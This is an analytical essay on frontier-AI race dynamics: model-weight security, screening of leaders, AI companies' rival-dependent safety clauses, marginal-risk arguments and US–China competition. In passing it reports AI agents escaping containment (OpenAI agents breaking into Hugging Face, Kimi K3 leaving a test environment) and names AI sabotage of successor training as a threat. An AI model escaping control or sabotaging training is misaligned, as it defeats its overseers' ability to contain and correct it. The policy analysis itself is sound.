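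If that is right, the companies may be able to keep out a cult, but not a dictator with a first-rate intelligence service. They may also have to improve their security just to remain as well protected as they are now. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human hackers, so a gang that obtained one could become as hard to stop as a state.

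The highest level of security requires buildings and hardware that companies must plan years in advance. If a developer builds a much more dangerous model before these are ready, thieves have more to gain from stealing it, and it is no harder to steal than earlier models.

Companies also need to protect their research. RAND finds that algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training more effective, are harder to guard than model weights because they are spread more widely. A thief who has only the insights still needs enough chips to train a model, so limiting access to computing power remains useful, though less so against someone who has stolen a finished model.

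A malevolent actor is a reason to develop AI faster mainly when it could soon build AI itself. If the actor would have to steal AI, the priority is to give fewer people access to the weights, watch for unusual copying and keep the most dangerous models off the internet.

### Screening people and limiting their power

Althaus and Baumann mainly propose developing measures of malevolence that are hard to cheat. Questionnaires are inadequate because a clever manipulator can give the right answers. Former colleagues may know more, but a manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. With much more scientific progress, brain scans might detect whether a person enjoys seeing others in pain. Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting embryos against dark traits, but consider it premature to advocate this publicly. Embryo selection would also come too late to affect who controls AI in the next few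 years.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests making non-malevolence a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful technologies, though it says the size of the problem is unclear. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* proposes testing politicians and AI company staff for malevolence, with the results used either to enforce a strict cut-off or only as information.

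A strict cut-off would be a mistake with any test likely to exist soon. Suppose that 4.5% of applicants are malevolent, and that a test misses one in five of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Only about 27% of the people it flags would be malevolent. A poor result could justify a closer look at someone's record, but not a rejection.

Testing could also be abused. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. *Reimagining malevolence* raises the objection that "malevolence" is a loaded word that shows little compassion, and it favours less arbitrary cut-offs. Stigma is also a practical problem, because people who fear being cast out will hide their worst tendencies, including from themselves.

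The careful developer's own leaders need checking too. *What is malevolence?* argues that dark traits are compatible with sincere moral convictions. Some of its authors took up the subject after dealing with narcissistic and manipulative people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. A narcissist may truly believe that nobody else can save the world. Bengio found that each American company believed it alone would deploy AI morally. A leader can hold that belief without being a narcissist, but having a noble mission doesn't rule out narcissism.

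Giving the careful developer's success a value of 1 assumes that good people will stay in charge. If each new leader has a 5% chance of being malevolent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the next six will be. That leader would legally gain control of an AI that obeys whoever runs the company, and defences against hackers would not prevent this.

Limits on any one person's control are therefore more useful than personality tests. A company could require several people to approve before anyone copies the AI's weights or changes its goals, keep records that its leaders can't erase, and give employees a safe way to report abuses to outsiders. These rules would also restrain a fanatic or a bribed employee, and they wouldn't require diagnosing anyone. They would slow some decisions, and they would work only if the chief executive couldn't suspend them or dismiss the people who enforce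 them.

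## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published rules on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. These policies name *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written that they may take fewer precautions if their competitors do, so their policies allow for the possibility that rivals are reckless.

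### What each company allows itself

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. An internal safety group advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the adjustment, but OpenAI is the main judge of whether it has met the other conditions.

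Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It added that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. It set no test for a rival's behaviour and promised no announcement. The company published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

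Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A footnote allowed the company to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

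By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the total risk, including its own share, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

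Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what other developers do from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. For example, the company will keep its existing protections against helping people with basic training make known biological weapons, but it "cannot commit to following" the stricter recommendations on its own.

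Anthropic now promises to delay only for what it calls highly capable models, and only in two situations. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

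| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| One is near the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Must delay until its safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
| None is near the threshold | Must delay until its safeguards are ready | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained |
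| All those near it have strong safeguards | Must delay until its safeguards are ready | Must delay until its safeguards are at least as good |

The second row probably matters most, because companies rarely know much about what their competitors are building. In 2025 Anthropic needed evidence of a reckless rival before it could relax its rules, whereas now it has to stop only if it has evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it can still pause in any circumstances, but it has not promised to do so without that evidence.

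Going ahead does carry some duties. If Anthropic thinks that the industry's systems pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by the risk that others create anyway, it must address four further subjects in its published risk report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

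The company may redact parts of the report's public version. When reasoning about what rivals do plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

None of the three companies appears to have invoked its clause. Anthropic's policy describes a future in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, and says this "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to everyone else's. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of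 15 July was low, and a company whose absolute risk is low does not need to cite a competitor's.

But a company that can rewrite its rules doesn't need to invoke an exception. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's report on the February rewrite. Anthropic gave up its promise because of what it expected competitors to do, and never had to show that a particular rival had passed a threshold without safeguards, as the old exception would have required.

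The new rules may soon be tested. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) contrasts this with the company's judgment a day earlier, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. METR thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

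The same threshold defines a highly capable model. Whether Anthropic now has to delay therefore depends on how soon it expects to have such a model, which isn't in the filing, and on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

### The argument from marginal risk

These clauses assume that a company should count only its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what would exist without it. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a known biological weapon, and one company's model will give that help to anyone who asks. If a second company blocks the request, the terrorist uses the first company's model instead. If the chance of an attack is 10% with either model and no higher with both, the second company's safeguards don't lower it while the first company's model remains available.

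The argument is sound only in the narrow case where the rival's model is as useful for the same harm and as easy to get. The best example would be a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it. If only a few vetted customers can use the rival's model, or if its maker fixes the fault within a week, the other company's safeguards still matter.

Other dangers add up across developers, as the risk of theft did. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, withdrawing one lowers the total risk from 19% to 10%, even though the rival's system is as dangerous as before.

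In general, if a company's own risk is *a* and its rival's is *r*, withdrawing lowers the total by *a*(1 − *r*). The rival's recklessness reduces the benefit only to the extent that the rival was likely to cause a catastrophe anyway:

| Rival's risk | Total with a second system at 10% | Total without it | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 37% | 30% | 7 |
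| 50% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 1 |

Even if a rival has a 50% chance of destroying everything, a second company's restraint keeps half the value it would have if the rival posed no such risk. A marginal-risk clause should therefore apply to particular dangers rather than to all of a company's safeguards.

Anthropic's policy covers several kinds of danger, and the argument applies to some more than others. It can apply to users who want help with known weapons, but it hardly applies to the danger that an AI working inside a company will sabotage the training of its successors, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that AI any more trustworthy. The argument partly applies to theft. A spy agency that can easily steal a similar model elsewhere loses little when one company improves its security. This is the strongest argument for Google DeepMind's reluctance to adopt some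 safeguards alone. But if the models differ, or the agency wants both, good security at one company still helps.

### What a company loses by stopping

The companies' argument is also about influence. Anthropic warns that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This could be true, depending on how much the rival's risk rises when the careful company loses its influence. In the two-system example, with both systems at 10%, the total risk is 19%, so withdrawing one does harm only if the rival's risk then rises above 19%. The careful company's presence would have to be roughly halving its rival's risk. If the careful company's own risk is only 2%, the total with both systems is 11.8%, and withdrawal does harm even if it raises the rival's risk only from 10% to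 12%.

The influence argument is therefore much stronger for a company whose own system is very safe. It is a weak argument for lowering safeguards, because doing so makes the company's own system riskier and its influence less beneficial. Many safeguards also set a company back much less than stopping development would. A company that keeps blocking questions about biological weapons may annoy some customers, but it can stay at the frontier.

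### Who sets the standard

Critics say these clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. When OpenAI added its clause, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of a race to the bottom (Fortune, 2025). In Polborn's model, careful players similarly loosen their restrictions to match the most eager one.

OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this. But a promise to stay more protective than a rival still ties OpenAI's minimum to the rival's standard. If safeguards were scored out of ten and the worst developer scored 2, a company at 8 could drop to 3 and still keep that part of the promise.

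The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is a better protection, provided that companies don't each consider only the risk they add themselves. If ten developers each decide that half a percentage point of extra risk isn't meaningful, and the risks are independent, together they add almost five points. Each developer should therefore consider the total risk if every developer with a similar clause used it.

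Loosening a requirement is also hard to detect when the original was vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

The companies reply that good practices spread too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had rejected which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a company in the lead, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

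Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic then draws others into two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety standards are far too low, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

Amodei's account of recruiting is believable, though it reflects well on the company he runs. But competitors who copy each other's good practices can also copy exceptions. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had a clause that depended on what rivals did, although that doesn't prove any of them copied it.

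Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is more useful than an exception that only loosens its rules, because it gives a rival under pressure reason to expect that Anthropic will be cautious too. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor at the threshold, so one indifferent or merely secretive company is enough to cancel it. Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but only for companies that give them access.

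### Rules that bind every large developer

A rule that binds every company weakens the case for these clauses, because a careful company no longer falls behind its rivals by obeying it. It also reduces the total risk more than one company can alone. In the example of two systems that each carry a 10% risk, one company that halves its own risk lowers the total from 19% to 14.5%. If a law makes both companies halve their risk, the total falls to just under 10%.

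Companies can also accept stricter limits when their rivals must follow them too. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so it can evidently show some restraint without a common rule. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

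Existing laws don't go that far. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves them to write most of its contents. A company can therefore include a clause that depends on what rivals do, use it, and still comply. The law makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a competitor can refuse to take part or change its mind.

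The EU's code of practice has the opposite effect to a rival clause. It commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as meeting and exceeding best practice. A company held to that standard has to compare itself with its most careful competitor instead of its least careful one. But the code binds only its signatories, and regulators still have to decide which practices count as the best.

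Even a strict national law would not cover developers in other countries, and companies would ask for exceptions that apply if a foreign rival goes ahead without safeguards. If lawmakers grant such an exception, a regulator should decide when it applies, because the regulator would have no product of its own to release. It could also demand evidence that the foreign system poses the same danger as the company's system and is as widely available.

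## Is China a reckless rival?

The foreign rival in American debates about AI is nearly always China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that many people in the industry tell him they aren't China experts and then defend American strategy with claims about China.

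### The case for an American lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, gives the fullest recent version of the case. It starts from the fact that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled AI companies near the frontier, and that the Chinese Communist Party controls China. Anthropic fears that the Party could replace the human enforcers it now depends on with AI, and repress people on a far larger scale. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications.

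The Chinese military buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that autonomously finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has tightened chip export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Chinese developers don't match a breakthrough American model released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheaper, and widely used abroad and by the Chinese state.

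Anthropic prefers the first version partly for safety reasons. It thinks that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about safety, but expects the talks to achieve more if America has a large lead.

A lead of that size may be feasible because Chinese companies are short of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centers and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of better models, then training their own models on them (*distillation*). US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

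Anthropic would profit from these policies because they hold back its competitors. But the argument is serious, and it doesn't assume that Chinese leaders are indifferent to catastrophe.

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks everything is over if America loses the AI race, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. Sheehan doubts this and says that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

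### Carelessness and repression

Advocates of an American lead often argue that Chinese developers would be careless, so their AI would be more likely to escape control. They often add that a Chinese victory would be bad even if the AI worked perfectly, because the government would use it to oppress people. In the comparison of pausing and racing, carelessness raises *d*, the risk of catastrophe if the rival builds the AI, and repression lowers *v*, the value of the rival's success.

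The two can look equally bad and still call for different policies, as an invented example shows. Both rivals here are certain to build:

| | Careless but benign rival | Careful but repressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe (*d*) | 60% | 20% |
| Value of the rival's success (*v*) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Value of pausing | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Value of pausing if shared safety research halves the risk | 0.63 | 0.41 |

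Sharing safety research does six times as much good with the careless rival as with the repressive one, where it mostly makes a bad outcome more certain.

The evidence for the two claims also differs. The Chinese government's repression at home is well documented and is a reason to set *v* low, although it is weaker evidence of whether Chinese leaders would try to rule other countries. The evidence on how carefully Chinese officials and developers handle dangerous systems is mixed.

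### What Chinese leaders and regulators have done

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report from September, says that an official Chinese safety framework included loss of control for the first time in September 2024. The framework said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and sought power. A year later, an expanded version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

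The strongest statement came in mid-November, when the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view.

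A government can say such things without intending to act on them. It may also mean something different by "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, included a threat to the political regime in his list of six main risks from AI, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). To such an official, "human control" may largely mean control by the Party.

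American leaders' statements are no more reassuring. In its 2025 AI plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, the Trump administration called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown, though after meeting Xi in November he said that the two would create "joint guardrails". The loudest American warnings come from inside the AI companies. Judging by official statements alone, the Chinese government looks at least as worried about losing control of AI as the American government.

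China also has more national rules than the United States. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Most earlier Chinese rules, such as those on deepfakes and protecting children, have little to do with preventing catastrophe. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2025 report quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, calls enforcement "selective and uneven". The United States has no comparable national law, though California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

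### What the companies test and release

Chinese developers have a clearly worse record on testing. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a US government center used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, also refused dangerous requests about weapons far less often than American models did.

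A competitor chose these figures, and a rival government produced one of them. Developers may also run tests that they don't publish. But the weights of these models are public, so anyone who doubts the published results can repeat those tests.

Chinese companies often release capable models as *open-weight*, which means anyone can download them and remove any safeguards. Openness also has some benefits for defenders. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform analyzed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

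Models have also escaped from American companies, as in that break-in. A month later, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American companies publish more, and their models refuse dangerous requests more often, but they are also the first to build more capable systems, which are more dangerous when handled with the same amount of care.

### What the two governments have agreed

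Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University. The Wire China notes that, according to American media, the planned topics for their summit included unexpected behavior by AI systems. There is reason for caution, because earlier dialogues between the two countries failed (Singer, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026).

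After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work. Washington was also tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the time (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

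None of these agreements limits how capable an AI either country may build. The Chinese government and the American president both rejected the September calls to slow down, so China's refusal doesn't show that it is the more reckless of the two.

### Which kind of rival China resembles

The evidence on China's national leaders best fits a sceptical rival. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close, while Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. People who expect AGI to emerge this way have less reason to fear a sudden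 loss of control.

Some Chinese scientists are far more alarmed. Yi Zeng, an AI researcher, told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on extinction risk from AI, collects statements like this one. Because it includes only promising signals, it leaves out evidence that points the other way.

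The companies look different from the government. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, so that they can use the results. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. A company that relies on others' safety research may be sceptical, pressured or indifferent, and its conduct so far doesn't show which.

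Chinese leaders seem unlikely to be fully indifferent to AI risk, because they are so anxious to stay in control, and an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's too. But we should be only modestly confident in any of these labels. The Soviet government signed the ban on germ weapons and then secretly expanded its program, and outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders tell each other. The most informative test would be how they respond if American developers visibly stopped, and no one has seen that yet.

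A rival that wants to keep going may still have to slow down. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who now campaigns for AI guardrails, calls the China argument a "self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026). Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Hyams thinks they advance mainly at the pace of the American models they distill, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. Anthropic cites much the same facts as a reason to tighten controls.

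How much this helps depends on the length of the pause. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and can follow the American path at normal speed, but move only 40% as fast once there is nobody ahead to copy. If American developers stopped for a year, the Chinese would catch up after six months and finish the year 2.4 months ahead. If they could keep up their normal speed without anyone to copy, they would finish six months ahead. If the American lead had been twelve months, the two sides would finish level in either case. Chinese dependence on American models therefore reduces what American developers lose from a short pause, but they would still lose their lead in a long one.

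### How defense comes to look like aggression

Two countries can end up in a *security dilemma* even if neither wants a conflict. One country takes steps to protect itself that make the other less safe. The second responds with protective steps of its own, and the first takes these as proof that it was right to worry.

Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners to find and fix flaws in their own software, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. In September, Chen Yixin named Mythos as a possible danger to China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. Anthropic worries about what the Chinese government would have done with the same model.

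Chip controls work in a similar way. The US government presents them as protection for its lead, but in East View Press' *AI for good*, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying describes American criticism of Chinese AI as a tool for "decoupling" the two economies and justifying tougher sanctions. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have more reason to subsidize their own chips and tolerate smuggling, which makes China look to Americans like a country determined to catch up by any means.

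Assuming that China will race can therefore help make it true. In 2025 *Against racing to AGI* cited research that found no support in Chinese rhetoric or spending for the claim that China was pursuing an AGI race. By September 2026 Thompson found experts less certain that China wasn't racing. American policy may have pushed Chinese companies in this direction, or they may have seen that the technology worked, and the timing fits both explanations.

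Still, this reasoning applies only to countries that mainly want to be safe. If Chinese leaders wanted dominance for its own sake, American restraint wouldn't satisfy them. Some defensive steps are also much less provocative than others. Better security at American data centers only makes it harder for China to steal from them, whereas a plan for permanent military superiority threatens China directly.

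### Two arguments that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' premises that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. If Chinese leaders share those beliefs, they will see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their country's existence, and they may attack its data centers before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself, in which case American victory would be far from certain.

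Losing control of a technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous. Even if it stayed under control, the few people directing it would have the same kind of advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race to protect democracy could end with one company or agency stronger than the rest of the American government. These risks weaken the case for the usual assumption that an American victory has a value of 1.

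So Katzke and Futerman expect both countries to prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

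Arms control treaties are rare largely because countries won't accept monitoring that exposes their other military secrets. They work best when inspectors can easily tell the banned activity from civilian work and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, so they consider political will a bigger obstacle than inspection. Their confidence about inspection now looks doubtful, because the companies that train the most advanced models also sell them to millions of customers, and they need the same kinds of chips to train the models as to run them for customers.

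The paper also contains an example in which racing is the better choice. In this example, the United States is close to building superintelligence, with a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. The United States therefore builds it, because the 10% risk from building is smaller than the 20% risk from holding back.

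That conclusion depends heavily on how bad Chinese dominance would be. If it is a third as bad as extinction, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), or 0.08, which is less than the 0.10 from building. The United States should then build only if there is more than a 25% chance that China will.

Those who think racing is unavoidable have two good replies. Leopold Aschenbrenner would say that no government could trust inspections when a lead of a few months might become permanent. Anthropic's argument partly escapes the objection, because Anthropic says in its paper that the competition has no finish line and calls for a lasting advantage instead of a single decisive win. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. But a lead of 12 to 24 months in very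 powerful AI could frighten Chinese leaders almost as much as a race to superintelligence would.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly that controlling AI wouldn't prevent its misuse, a preventive war, or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Laws and treaties take time, however fast the technology moves. Safety tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next replaces it.

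They also question how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. AI may give a decisive advantage only to a country that is many steps ahead, and a rival can prevent such a lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centers.

They express these points by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome for one country | Usual view of the race | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
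| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

These changes alone don't make restraint the better choice. In the last column, racing does just as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so any doubt about whether the rival will hold back still favors racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint therefore also depends on their claim that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when the country races, restraint is better when it lowers the chance of the rival racing below two thirds. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and they take no position on whether to race against an opponent certain to race no matter what, because they consider such an opponent unrealistic.

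### If China won't stop on its own

Even if they are wrong and Chinese leaders would build superintelligence whatever anyone else did, the United States would still have several options. A country that wants to build it may lack the means, fear punishment or change its mind. The table below uses the first case of the original comparison, in which racing was worth 0.60 and pausing while a rival was certain to build it was worth 0.35. The effects of each policy are invented.

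| Policy | Assumed effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Outpace China and use the lead for caution | 90% chance of winning, 10% risk for the winner | 0.84 |
| Outpace China at full speed | 90% chance of winning, 35% risk for the winner | 0.62 |
| Pause and deny China chips and models | 40% chance that China builds | 0.68 |
| Pause and threaten sabotage | 30% chance that China builds, 10% chance of a catastrophic war | 0.66 |
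| Pause and persuade Chinese leaders of the danger | 50% chance that China builds | 0.63 |

**Outpacing** works if the lead is large and lasting, and the leader uses it to be more careful. The top two rows have the same chance of victory, so their results differ only because of what the leader does with its time. Anthropic's paper says a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but a lead doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Competition among American companies could use up that time even if China were far behind.

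Denying China chips works as long as chips remain the bottleneck and the controls have no large gaps. The controls currently have several. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The US government has also reopened some sales of Nvidia chips to China. One study estimates that with stronger controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

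Denying China stolen model weights would also require much better security than the companies have now.

Unlike outpacing, denial doesn't require American developers to hurry, which is an important advantage. It also works whatever the rival believes, so it suits an indifferent rival. It probably won't work forever, because better algorithms and Chinese-made chips will gradually reduce the need for American chips.

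Deterrence relies on a threat to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. It works if each side can find the other's most advanced projects and damage them without starting a war, and if both sides know this. A rival indifferent to the danger of AI itself might still respect the threat of sabotage.

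Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that those conditions would last. Once data centers were well defended against hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only way left to attack them. A government could also misjudge what was inside a building and strike the wrong one, and training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to find. They think deterrence could slow AI for a time but not stop it. In the example, threatening sabotage beats racing as long as the added chance of a catastrophic war is below about 18%. This comparison assumes that racing carries no risk of war, though in reality it would carry some.

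**Persuasion** works if Chinese leaders honestly think the risk of catastrophe is small and would trust evidence that it isn't. The economics writer Noah Smith argues for it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), saying that China needs to become "properly scared". If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to stop is stable once both sides put the risk above 10%. In a survey Smith cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5–10% and their average estimate was 15–20%. So Chinese leaders could accept the median expert's estimate and still want to break an agreement.

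Warnings can also backfire. A leader who hears that AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous may believe only that it will be powerful. If the warnings triple the value he places on winning, the threshold for a stable agreement rises from 10% to 25%. Chinese AI companies may be especially prone to this mistake. jacquesthibs has the impression that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

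Evidence would be more convincing than an American executive's essay if Chinese experts could reproduce it. Kimi K3's escape in Britain is a promising example, because Chinese researchers can study their own model without relying on a competitor's claims. American developers could help supply such evidence without pausing first, so they would lose little if the attempt failed.

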